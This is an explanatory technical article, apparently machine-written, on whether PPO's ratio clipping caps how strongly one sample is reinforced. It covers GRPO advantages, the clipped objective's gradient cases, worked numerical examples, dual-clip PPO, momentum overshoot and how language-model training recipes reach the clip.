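# Does PPO's ratio clipping cap how much one sample can be reinforced?

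## How PPO turns reward into a change in behaviour

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and first applied to simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later adopted it for training language models, and many now use its descendants. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of actions that turned out worse. Clipping restrains how far one batch of experience moves those probabilities. If extra reward stops producing extra reinforcement beyond some point, it would matter whether a trained model had come to pursue reward or reinforcement.

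### From an answer to an advantage

A language model asked "What is 17 × 24?" writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the mapping from the text so far to these probabilities is called the policy (written π), and each choice of a token is called an action. A sample is one token of one answer, together with the text before it.

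When the answer is complete, a checker compares its final number with the correct answer, 408, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses this pass-or-fail reward. For tasks without a checker, such as essays or advice, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. Its scores can be any number.

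The return of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it. Many applications shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language-model training normally does no discounting (γ = 1). If the only reward comes at the end, every token of an answer then has the same return, so a useful step such as "17 × 20 = 340" gets the same credit as a stray remark in the next line.

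A return of 1 for a correct answer is more informative if the model solves the problem 5 times in 100 than if it solves it 95 times in 100. Training therefore compares the return with a baseline, an estimate of the expected return from that context. The advantage, A, is the return minus the baseline. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction, provided the baseline does not depend on the action taken.

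PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a further network that predicts the return from each token onwards. For a language model this is usually another network of about the same size, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave that burden as a reason to do without it. The method it introduced, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline:

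A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

R_i is the reward of answer i, and every token in that answer receives the advantage A_i. Suppose the model writes four answers to 17 × 24 and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. The other common convention gives 0.5, which makes the advantages +1.5 and −0.5.

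| Correct answers in the group of four | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none in the group |

A correct answer gets a reward of 1 in every row. Making that reward larger would not change the advantages. If a correct answer got 100 instead, the mean and the standard deviation would both grow a hundredfold, and the advantage in the first row would still be 1.73. In a group of G answers, no reward can raise an answer's advantage above the square root of G − 1, which is 1.73 for a group of four.

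That ceiling comes from dividing by the group's spread, not from clipping. Some variants lack it. Lambert describes one, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread, because dividing inflates the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers agree. Under Dr. GRPO, the answer that earned 100 would have an advantage of 75.

### The push on a single token

The plain policy gradient is the simplest way to turn an advantage into a change in the model. For each sample, it computes

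A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the context, a is the token that followed, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that token in that context. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises log π(a | s) fastest. Training averages these terms over many samples and moves the parameters a short way in the resulting direction.

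The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes a token more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. In the example, each token of the correct answer is pushed up three times as strongly as each token of a wrong answer is pushed down. Doubling a sample's advantage doubles its push, and the formula sets no limit on this scaling.

### Several steps on one batch

Strictly, the policy gradient is valid only for samples drawn from the current policy. After one update the policy has changed, so the samples are slightly out of date. Discarding them and generating new ones after every update would keep the gradient valid, but this is slow when each answer may be thousands of tokens long.

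Practitioners instead collect a large batch of answers, record their probabilities under the policy that produced them (the old policy), split the batch into minibatches, and take one gradient step on each. A full pass through the batch is an epoch, and the original PPO runs several epochs before it collects new data.

The amount of reuse varies. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch is common. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trains a model to reason at length, generates 8,192 answers at a time and splits them into 16 minibatches for a single epoch, so the last step uses samples from a policy 15 updates old. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trains agents to search collections of text, splits each batch of 256 questions into minibatches of 32, also for one epoch, which gives eight steps. *DeepSeekMath* makes only one update per batch, so the current and old policies are identical whenever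 it computes a gradient.

Reusing a batch is risky because its samples provide little evidence about policies that differ much from the old one. Suppose the one correct answer in the group of four opened with an odd shortcut that happens to work for 17 × 24. Each further pass over the batch pushes up the probability of the shortcut's tokens again, based on the same single success. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns of this case, where an action looked good only because of noise or a lucky run. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes a second problem. A policy that has changed a lot reaches situations that were rare in the batch, where the gradient estimate is unreliable. For example, a model that now opens most of its answers with the shortcut will write continuations that few of the samples covered.

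Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) reported in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps on the plain objective often led to "destructively large policy updates". They also compared limited and unlimited updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The objective averaged −0.39 with no limit on the change, worse than acting at random, and 0.82 with clipping at its best setting. One task, a running robot called half cheetah, accounts for the negative average, and the networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units. The experiment is good evidence that reusing samples without limiting the change can fail badly, but weak evidence about how often it would do so in a language model.

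### From a trust region to a clip

Any limit needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. For a single sample, PPO and its predecessor use the ratio

r = π(a | s) ÷ π_old(a | s)

which divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the old one. It starts at 1. If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote the answer and has 0.12 now, r is 1.2. Multiplying the advantage by the ratio corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the samples, and the average of rA over the batch estimates how much the new policy would gain in the contexts that the old one visited. At r = 1 the gradient of rA is the plain policy gradient.

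Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, started from a gap in the theory. A sufficiently small step that improves this estimate also improves true performance, but nothing says how small is sufficient. They filled the gap with a guarantee:

true performance of the new policy ≥ estimated performance − C · D

D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any context. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. C equals 4γ · A_max ÷ (1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest absolute advantage. If the advantages are exact, maximizing the right-hand side never makes the policy worse.

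C is too large to be practical. At γ = 0.99 it is 39,600 times A_max, and so large a penalty permits only tiny steps. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the formula for C divides by zero. The practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximizes the average of rA while keeping the average KL divergence between the two policies below a chosen number, δ. The policies within that limit form the trust region. They are close enough to the old policy that its samples are still a fair guide to how they would perform.

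TRPO needs extra computation to enforce this limit, and the amount grows with the size of the network. In Lee's account, each update first approximates the constrained problem near the old policy, then uses an iterative routine called conjugate gradients to find a direction, and finally shortens the step until the measured divergence is within bounds and the estimate has improved. Schulman and colleagues (2017) add that TRPO does not work with networks that include random noise during training, or with ones whose policy and value model share parameters.

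PPO was their cheaper substitute. It has no separate constraint, and ordinary gradient steps can maximize its objective, which takes only a few changed lines of code. Each sample contributes

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

and training maximizes the average of these terms over the batch. As before, r is the ratio and A the advantage, which stays fixed while the model trains on the batch. The number ε sets the width of the clip range, from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The function clip returns r when r lies inside that range and the nearer edge when it does not, and min takes the smaller of the two products. The effect is that a sample's own term stops pushing once the probability has moved past the range in the direction that the advantage favours.

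In the robotics comparison, ε = 0.2 scored best. The average score was 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3, and the best of several KL penalties reached 0.74. *GrepSeek* still uses 0.2, so its clipping range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. *DeepSeek-R1* used a much larger ε of 10 in its first reinforcement learning stage, which puts the upper limit at 11.

GRPO uses PPO's clipped objective with group-relative advantages and a separate ratio for each token. It often adds a KL penalty, which measures distance from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. The ratio instead compares the current policy with the one that generated the current batch, so the KL penalty is not a trust region around that policy. *GrepSeek* uses the clip without the KL penalty.

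Lee stresses that clipping discourages large updates without enforcing a hard trust region. TRPO measures the divergence between the old and new policies and rejects a step that exceeds the limit, whereas PPO only changes what each sample contributes to the objective.

### Reward and reinforcement

Reward is a number that a checker or a reward model gives to an outcome. Reinforcement is the change that training makes to the probability of an action. In GRPO, the baseline, the division by the group's spread, the learning rate and the clip all affect how a reward changes that probability. Bista explains that, because of the baseline, training reinforces an answer for being better than the others in its group, and a high absolute reward is not enough. When all four answers to 17 × 24 are correct, each earns the full reward but has zero advantage, so none is reinforced. An answer that a reward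 model scores at −2 is reinforced if the rest of its group scored −5.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that in algorithms such as PPO, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and need not become something the trained model aims at. In the first version of the essay, Turner also described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but later withdrew that claim as not true of policy gradients in general and kept the narrower one about actions. The essay's larger thesis, that trained agents will probably not value reward above all else, drew objections from the start. The distinction between the two quantities does not depend on that thesis and applies equally to a network that has no aims.

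## The case that clipping caps what one sample can reinforce

The argument that clipping puts a ceiling on reinforcement needs only a little calculus, applied to one sample's term in the PPO objective:

L = min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

L is flat, and its gradient is zero, once r rises above 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage or falls below 1 − ε for a token with a negative advantage. That threshold is the sample's cap. It doesn't depend on the size of the advantage, so a token with an advantage of 50 has the same cap as one with an advantage of 0.5.

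### The gradient in each case

The old probability stays fixed while the model trains on the batch, so the gradient of r is r · ∇log π. Multiplying by the advantage gives the gradient of the unclipped product:

∇(rA) = A · r · ∇log π

This is the plain policy gradient for the sample, scaled by how far its probability has already moved.

If A is positive, the smaller of the two products is the one with the smaller ratio, so L = A · min(r, 1 + ε). If A is negative, the smaller product is the more negative one, which has the larger ratio, so L = A · max(r, 1 − ε). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves both identities for GRPO. Four cases follow:

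| Advantage | Ratio | Value of L | Gradient of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below 1 + ε | rA | A · r · ∇log π (pushes up) |
| positive | above 1 + ε | (1 + ε)A | 0 |
| negative | above 1 − ε | rA | A · r · ∇log π (pushes down) |
| negative | below 1 − ε | (1 − ε)A | 0 |

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same gradient for language models and includes the KL penalty that GRPO often adds. The penalty contributes β(π_ref ÷ π − 1) · ∇log π, where β is its weight and π_ref is the token's probability under the reference model. Clipping does not affect this term. If a rewarded token has passed its cap and is more probable than under the reference model, the only term left for that token lowers its probability.

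Clipping can take effect only after the ratio has moved away from 1. On the first gradient step of a new batch, every ratio is 1, provided the software computes old and current probabilities in the same way, so clipping changes nothing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping can therefore be switched on without having any effect. This is true of DeepSeekMath, which makes only one update per batch. The case for a cap applies to training that takes several steps on each batch.

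### Why the objective takes the minimum

Suppose a token in the correct answer to 17 × 24 has an advantage of +1.73, but updates from other samples have cut its probability by 30%, so that r = 0.7, below the clip range. Because PPO's objective includes the min, the gradient is 1.73 × 0.7 × ∇log π, and the sample still pushes the probability up with 70% of the weight it had at the start. If the objective dropped the min and used only clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A, the gradient would be zero whenever r was outside the clip range, and the sample could not help restore the token's probability.

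According to *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020), clipping leaves a sample's gradient unchanged if r is within ε of 1, or if r has moved opposite to the sign of A (below 1 when A is positive, above 1 when A is negative).

The objective thus excludes gains beyond the cap but includes every loss in full, so it is a pessimistic estimate that is never higher than the unclipped objective. Schulman and colleagues plotted it for the first update of a simulated hopping robot, along a straight line from the old parameters through the updated ones. The clipped objective peaked at the updated policy, at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old one. Past that peak, it excluded further gains from samples whose probabilities had moved in the right direction but still included losses from those whose probabilities had moved in the wrong direction.

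In the paper's robotics comparison, the average score differed between the three values of ε, which also suggests that the cap was active in practice. If the ratios had rarely reached the edges of the range, moving the edges should have made little difference. The paper gives no error bars for these averages, so the differences may partly be noise.

### A worked example

A policy with two actions and one parameter θ illustrates the effect. The first action has probability π = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ), so ∇log π = 1 − π. Suppose the first action's old probability is 0.1, ε is 0.2, and the batch holds a single sample of that action. Each step adds 0.05 times the gradient to θ.

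With A = 1, the first gradient is 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The parameter rises by 0.045 and the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.1041, a ratio of 1.041. Repeating the calculation gives these ratios:

| After step | A = 1, with clipping | A = 5, with clipping | A = 5, without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.041 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.086 | 1.22 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.133 | 1.22 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 1.185 | 1.22 | 2.74 |
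| 5 | 1.240 | 1.22 | 3.82 |

With A = 1, the ratio crosses 1.2 on the fifth step, after which the gradient is zero and the probability stays at 0.124. With A = 5, the ratio crosses 1.2 on the first step and the probability stays at 0.122. Five times the advantage produces no extra reinforcement. The clip cannot shorten the step that crosses the cap, so both ratios end slightly above 1.2, and the smaller advantage overshoots by slightly more. Without clipping, the larger advantage would have raised the probability to 0.38 after five steps, and it would still be rising.

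### What the size of the advantage still affects

At r = 1, the term equals A. For a rewarded token, it can rise to (1 + ε)A, a gain of εA. For a penalized token, it can rise from −|A| to −(1 − ε)|A|, a gain of ε|A|. At ε = 0.2, a token with an advantage of 5 can therefore add 1.0 to its term, and a token with an advantage of 1 can add 0.2. The possible gain grows with the size of the advantage, even though the clip range stays the same.

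This matters because all samples share the same network, and an update that raises one token's probability can lower another's. Training follows the sum of the gradients, so a sample with a larger advantage has more influence on the update. Its probability also moves faster, as the worked example showed.

The competition is clearest when the same token appears in the same context in answers with different outcomes. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of two answers that differ only in their last token. GRPO assigns the eight tokens before it a positive advantage in one answer and a negative advantage in the other.

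Suppose the correct answer to 17 × 24 and one wrong answer open with the same token, and no other answer does. Their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. While the token's ratio r is below 1.2, the two gradients add up to 1.15 · r · ∇log π, so the token becomes more likely. Above 1.2, the correct answer contributes no gradient, and the wrong answer's gradient makes the token less likely. With only these two samples, the ratio settles near 1.2, and it would settle there even if the positive advantage were 173. The relative sizes of the advantages determine whether the token becomes more or less likely, and the clip range limits how far its probability can move.

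For pass-or-fail rewards there is also a limit on the whole group. *When Right Meets Wrong* shows that GRPO's objective for one question, without the KL penalty, equals

σ × (average clipped ratio of correct answers − average clipped ratio of wrong answers)

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The difference in brackets starts at 0 and cannot exceed 2ε. With one correct answer in four, σ is 0.433, so at ε = 0.2 the question can add at most 0.173 to the objective. Half of that would come from the correct answer and half from the three wrong ones.

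Under a KL penalty, unlike under clipping, a larger advantage justifies a larger change in behaviour. Hsu and colleagues study an objective that subtracts β times the KL divergence of the new policy from the old. If the advantages are known exactly, the best new policy multiplies each action's old probability by e^(A/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. For the two-action policy from the worked example, with β = 5, the best ratio for the first action is 1.195 if its advantage exceeds the second's by 1 and 2.32 if it exceeds the second's by 5, whereas the clipping cap is 1.2 in both cases.

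Mahmoud and Kaabouch (2026), in *Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO*, object that standard PPO gives every sample the same clipping range regardless of how reliable its update is. They let the width of that range, ε, grow with the size of the advantage and the action's current probability, and compared this with standard PPO on three small control tasks. The average final return rose from 20 to 123 on a lunar landing task and from −91 to −84 on a swing-up task, but fell from 388 to 185 on balancing a pole. These results are weak evidence about the idea because ε varied only between 0.195 and 0.205, each method had three runs per task, and standard PPO's scores on the landing task had a standard deviation of 73. The differences are more likely due to chance than to a 2.5% change in ε.

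### Clipping as a classification rule

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, describe the same mechanism as a classification problem. They show that each clipped term has the same gradient as

−|A| · max(0, ε − sign(A)(r − 1))

For a rewarded token below its cap, the expression equals rA − (1 + ε)A, which differs from L only by an amount that does not depend on r. Above the cap, both the expression and L are constant. For a penalized token, the two again differ by a constant.

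The max(…) part is the hinge loss, best known from support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes. The loss is positive until the classifier places an example on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin, and zero after that. In PPO, the sign of the advantage is the label, r − 1 is the classifier's output, ε is the margin, and the absolute advantage is the example's weight. Because the weight multiplies the loss, an example beyond the margin contributes nothing, however large its advantage.

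*Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, starts from a lemma about policy improvement that can be used to justify the cap. Under the lemma, a new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state if it never lowers the probability of an action with a positive advantage and never raises the probability of an action with a negative one. This condition depends only on the signs of the advantages, not their sizes. On this reading, when a sample is past its cap, the probability of its action has already changed in the direction improvement requires and doesn't need to change further.

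The 2023 paper also proves that a version of clipped PPO converges to an optimal policy, and that the clip range affects only a constant in the convergence rate. The range changes how many steps have an effect, but not the size of each step. The proof uses entropic mirror descent instead of ordinary gradient steps, and its neural network result assumes wide, two-layer networks. It therefore gives the argument some support for language models, but only by analogy.

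The sign of an advantage can be enough because training re-estimates the advantages for every batch. An action that beats a low baseline has a positive advantage at first, but once the policy finds something better, the baseline rises and that action's advantage turns negative. The policy has to find the better action first, though, and a cap on each sample's rise does not prevent it from settling on a worse one before then. Hsu and colleagues tested clipped PPO with 100 actions, where half earned 0, half earned about 0.5 and one averaged 1. If a batch missed the best action, training raised the middling ones towards their cap, which made the best action rarer in the next batch. About half of the runs got stuck on a middling action. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, clipping still failed in 15% of runs, while the KL penalty described above succeeded in all 20.

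### Where the cap is uneven

So far the cap has looked the same for every token. In ratio terms it is, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so a ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ π_old. A rewarded token can never reach the upper cap if

π_old > 1 ÷ (1 + ε)

At ε = 0.2 this threshold is 0.833. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the upper limit "mathematically vacuous" for tokens with probabilities above it. The lower limit can be reached for any token, since any probability can fall by a fifth.

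| Old probability | Upper cap | Lower cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.833 | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| 0.95 | out of reach | 0.76 |

A rewarded token that starts at a probability of 0.95 keeps its gradient however often the batch repeats, and the gradient fades only because ∇log π shrinks as the probability approaches 1. This exception to the cap may cover a good share of ordinary text. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that pretrained language models put most of their probability on a few tokens in each context. A larger ε exempts more tokens. At ε = 10, which DeepSeek-R1 used in its first stage, any token with an old probability above 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.091, is free of the upper cap. Even so, the exception permits little extra change at ε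 = 0.2, because a token that starts above 0.833 has less than 0.167 left to gain.

Clipping tightly limits how much a rare token's probability can rise. Li and colleagues consider a token with an old probability of 0.08. At ε = 0.2, its probability can rise by only 0.016 before clipping removes its gradient, although it has room to rise by 0.92. Allowing a rise of 0.4 would take an ε of about 5. The same setting would allow a token at 0.8 to rise by 4.0, twenty times the 0.2 available. This is one reason for clip-higher, which raises only the upper limit of the clipping range.

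The clipping range is also asymmetric on a log scale, the natural scale for changes that multiply. The logarithm of 1.2 is +0.182 and that of 0.8 is −0.223, so the range allows a larger decrease than increase. If a token's ratio ends one batch at 1.2 and the next at 0.8, its probability is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times what it was originally. After ten such pairs of batches, it is 0.66 times the original.

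Downward moves are slower, however, because the gradient contains r as a factor, which strengthens updates as the ratio rises and weakens them as it falls. In the two-action example with A = −1, the ratio goes 0.960, 0.923, 0.889, 0.856, 0.826, 0.798. It crosses the lower cap in six steps, compared with five to cross the upper cap when A = +1.

Clipping the logarithm of the ratio would let an action's log-probability rise or fall by the same amount before clipping applies. Schulman and colleagues tried this in 2017 and found it no better. Huang and colleagues also tested a logarithmic version, on a simplified form of the Atari game Breakout. It averaged 12.2 over five runs, against 21.5 for standard PPO. The comparison is weak evidence, because standard PPO's scores had a standard deviation of 19.4.

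### Penalized tokens that have become likelier

In one of the four cases, there is no effective limit on how strongly a sample can push the policy. When A is negative and r is large, clipping does not apply, so the gradient is A · r · ∇log π and scales with r. A token's ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ π_old, but that limit is 1,000 if the token's old probability was 0.001.

This can happen when other samples in the batch raise a token that also occurred in a failed answer. It can also happen when the samples come from an outdated policy. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met the second problem while training an agent to play the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their system drew its samples from many policies, some of which differed considerably from the current one. They added a second limit for negative advantages, and called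 the method dual-clip PPO:

max( min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), cA )

The constant c is greater than 1, and the experiments used c = 3 and ε = 0.2. With these values, a token with A = −1 and r = 5 has a standard term of −5 and a dual-clip term of −3.

Beyond r = c, the term is flat and its gradient is zero. With c = 3, a penalized token whose probability has more than tripled therefore gets no downward push from its own sample. Dual-clip PPO gives up some of the correction that the min preserves in order to protect against extreme updates.

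The evidence that this trade-off is worthwhile is mixed. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) compared agents trained with and without the second limit in the same game and found the dual-clip version slightly better. Liu and Chen tested dual clipping on a language model, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with four steps per batch. The average ratio was 1.0002 and only 0.215% of tokens had ratios above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40, which is possible only if the token's old probability was below 0.025.

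| Method (4-billion-parameter model) | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| Dual-clip, c = 3 | 34.5% | 61.7% |
| GRPO with penalized tokens also clipped above 1.2 | 37.7% | 67.2% |

The last row is a partial version of Liu and Chen's method. It also clips rewarded tokens whose ratios have fallen below 0.8, and it reached 38.3% and 70.3%. Judging by their results, the value of the limit on penalized tokens matters more than having some finite limit, which is the opposite of what they conclude. A limit of 3 achieved almost nothing, and loosening their limit from 1.2 to 1.3 cut the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, from about 0.39 to 0.045. All of these runs used the same random seed and one family of small models, so the best limit for larger models is still unknown.

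## The case that clipping does not cap the change itself

Clipping flattens one sample's term in the objective, but the sample's probability can still rise for other reasons. Lee writes that clipping limits the incentive, "not the probability ratio or KL divergence itself". Wang, He and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO restrains probability ratios but does not strictly keep them within the clip range.

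A probability can pass its cap through one large step, updates from other samples, or momentum in the optimizer. The cause affects whether extra reward brings extra reinforcement, because the size of a step and the momentum it leaves behind depend partly on the sample's own advantage, while updates from other samples do not.

### One large step

On the first gradient step on a batch sampled from the current policy, clipping has no effect, so each sample's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its advantage. Clipping also does not limit the size of that step.

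With the same two-action policy (old probability 0.1, ε = 0.2, step size 0.05) and an advantage of 50, the first gradient is 50 × 0.9 = 45, so θ rises by 2.25 and the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.513. The ratio reaches 5.13 before clipping has any effect. Clipping then sets the gradient to zero, which stops further movement but does not undo the step, and the next batch starts from an old probability of 0.513.

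| Advantage | Ratio after one step | Ratio after five steps, with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 5.13 | 5.13 |
| 100 | 9.09 | 9.09 |

In this example, the clip works as a ceiling only for a middle range of advantages. At an advantage of 0.5, the five steps end before the ratio reaches the cap. Between 1 and 5, the ratio ends between 1.2 and 1.5, and a larger advantage does not reliably give a larger ratio, because the result depends on how close the ratio was to the cap before the last unclipped step. Above about 4.55, the first step alone takes the ratio past the cap, and a larger advantage again gives more reinforcement, until the probability approaches 1.

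Hsu and colleagues built a small task in which a single step does lasting damage. The policy, a Gaussian (a bell curve with an adjustable centre and width), picks a number. The reward has a narrow, high peak around −0.9 and is only random noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. The policy moved to the peak and narrowed, then drifted away after about ten iterations, and the reward dropped. For a Gaussian, ∇log π grows as the curve narrows, so one sample far from the centre can produce a very large step. After such a step, the policy receives only random rewards and is too narrow to sample the peak again.

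Language models are less exposed to this failure. They compute token probabilities with a softmax function, and the derivative of log π with respect to a token's own score is 1 − π, which never exceeds 1. GRPO's advantages also can't exceed the square root of G − 1, which is 2.6 for a group of 8 answers and 11.3 for a group of 128. Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels a uniform rise in rewards, so an advantage lengthens the step only if it is large relative to the others. A fivefold jump in one update is therefore unlikely. But however small the first step is, a token with twice the advantage still gets twice the push on that step.

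### Other samples move the same parameters

Clipping removes one sample's gradient, but the rest of the batch can still change that sample's probability. Suppose two contexts share the parameter θ, and raising θ makes the rewarded action more likely in both. The action's old probability is 0.1 in the first context and 0.5 in the second. The first sample reaches its cap, a probability of 0.12, when θ has risen by 0.205. The second sample's gradient keeps raising θ until it reaches its own cap of 0.6, when θ has risen by 0.405. The first action's probability is then 0.143, a ratio of 1.43 rather than the capped 1.2. If the second action had started at 0.9, its cap would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so its gradient would keep raising both probabilities for as long as training reused the batch.

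Wang and colleagues prove in general that a sample's ratio can move further out of range even after clipping has removed that sample's own gradient. This happens when a step along the gradient of the whole batch's objective would move the ratio in the direction the sample's advantage favours, provided the step is small enough. Using a million samples from standard control tasks, they found that this condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

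This lets an action's probability rise past the clipping threshold, but the extra rise doesn't depend on that action's own reward. In the example, the second sample causes the entire rise in the first action's probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.43, and a higher reward for the first action would not have increased it further. If the second sample's advantage had been negative, it would have pushed the first action's probability back down.

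### Momentum carries the policy past the cap

Adam does not apply each gradient directly. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v, and moves each parameter in proportion to m ÷ √v. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this carries the policy past the clip boundary. Their argument has four steps:

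1. While the ratio is inside the clip range, successive gradients point the same way and m builds up in that direction.
2. The ratio crosses the cap and the gradient becomes zero. At each later step m shrinks to β₁ times its previous value and v to β₂ times its previous value, where β₁ and β₂ are Adam's two decay settings.
3. The update therefore shrinks by a factor of only β₁ ÷ √β₂ per step. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, that is 0.923, so the first step after the crossing is still 92% as long as the one before it.
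4. The direction has not changed, so the ratio moves deeper into the clipped region. The fifth such step is still about two-thirds of the original length.

Added together, those five steps move the parameters about four times as far as the last unclipped step did.

The proof assumes that the whole gradient vanishes, which requires every sample to be past its cap at once and the loss to have no KL penalty. In a real batch, other samples keep contributing, so v hardly shrinks, and one sample's remaining push is multiplied by β₁ at each step, falling to 90% after one step and 59% after five. Fontana and colleagues get the same two figures for ordinary gradient steps with momentum. They derive the overshoot but do not measure it in a training run, so its typical size in language models is unknown.

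For the two-action policy with A = 1 and plain gradient steps, the ratio stopped at 1.24. If each step follows a running average of gradients with β₁ = 0.9, the ratio crosses the cap on the eleventh step, at 1.22. Five more steps take it to 1.36, and it would approach 1.58 if training stayed on the batch. Momentum spreads the effect of each gradient over many later steps, and clipping stops new gradients but does not remove those already in the average. Because those gradients were proportional to the sample's advantage, this part of the overshoot does depend on the sample's own reward.

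### How far ratios moved in simulated robots

Wang and colleagues trained standard PPO on six simulated robotics tasks, with ε = 0.2 and ten runs per task, and measured the ratios after the policy finished training on each batch. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the clip range. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on nearly every task, although the upper cap was 1.2. The ratios outside the range include some that had moved against their advantage, where the clip does not apply, so the share of samples that had passed their caps was smaller.

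They also show that even a ratio that stays inside the clipping range leaves most of the policy unconstrained. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains a sample of the first action. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the sampled action's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite because the third action is no longer possible. A language model chooses among tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens at each position, and the sample's ratio measures the change in only one token's probability.

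In the same experiments, clipping still made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues widened the range to ε = 0.6 or removed the clip, the largest ratios and KL divergences grew considerably, with the largest KL divergence reaching 40 on some tasks at ε = 0.6. Both versions failed on every task, and their scores fluctuated widely during training.

That result was partly a response to Ilyas and colleagues, who had argued in 2018 that PPO owes its performance more to optimization tricks such as reward scaling than to clipping. When they kept the clip but removed the tricks, training failed. Wang and colleagues found that it also failed when they removed only the clip. These findings are compatible, since PPO seems to have needed both on these tasks. The second experiment is more useful for the question of a cap because it shows that a limit can hold back most of the change even when ratios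 often exceed it.

### When language-model training reaches the cap

Robot-control experiments typically make several passes over each batch, but language-model training often makes only one. DeepSeekMath makes a single update per batch, so the clip never acts. Each sample is reinforced in proportion to its full advantage, and only the way the advantage is calculated limits that reinforcement.

DeepSeek-R1 and GrepSeek take several steps per batch but make only one pass, so each sample contributes to a single gradient. If a sample is in the first minibatch, it gets a push proportional to its advantage. If it is in a later one, updates from other samples may already have moved its ratio past the cap, in which case it gets no push. Otherwise it gets the full push, A · r · ∇log π. In such a recipe, the clip can exclude a sample, but it doesn't limit the push from a sample it admits, so doubling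 that sample's advantage still doubles its push. A sample's own advantage doesn't affect whether it is admitted, except through momentum or other samples with a similar reward.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 technical report on a reasoning model, describes asynchronous training in which ratios can differ from 1 from the start. Some machines keep generating answers while others update the model. The generating machines receive new parameters every 5 gradient steps, and training discards an answer only if the policy that produced it is more than 8 of these deliveries (40 gradient steps) old. A sample's ratio can therefore be past its cap before training first uses the sample.

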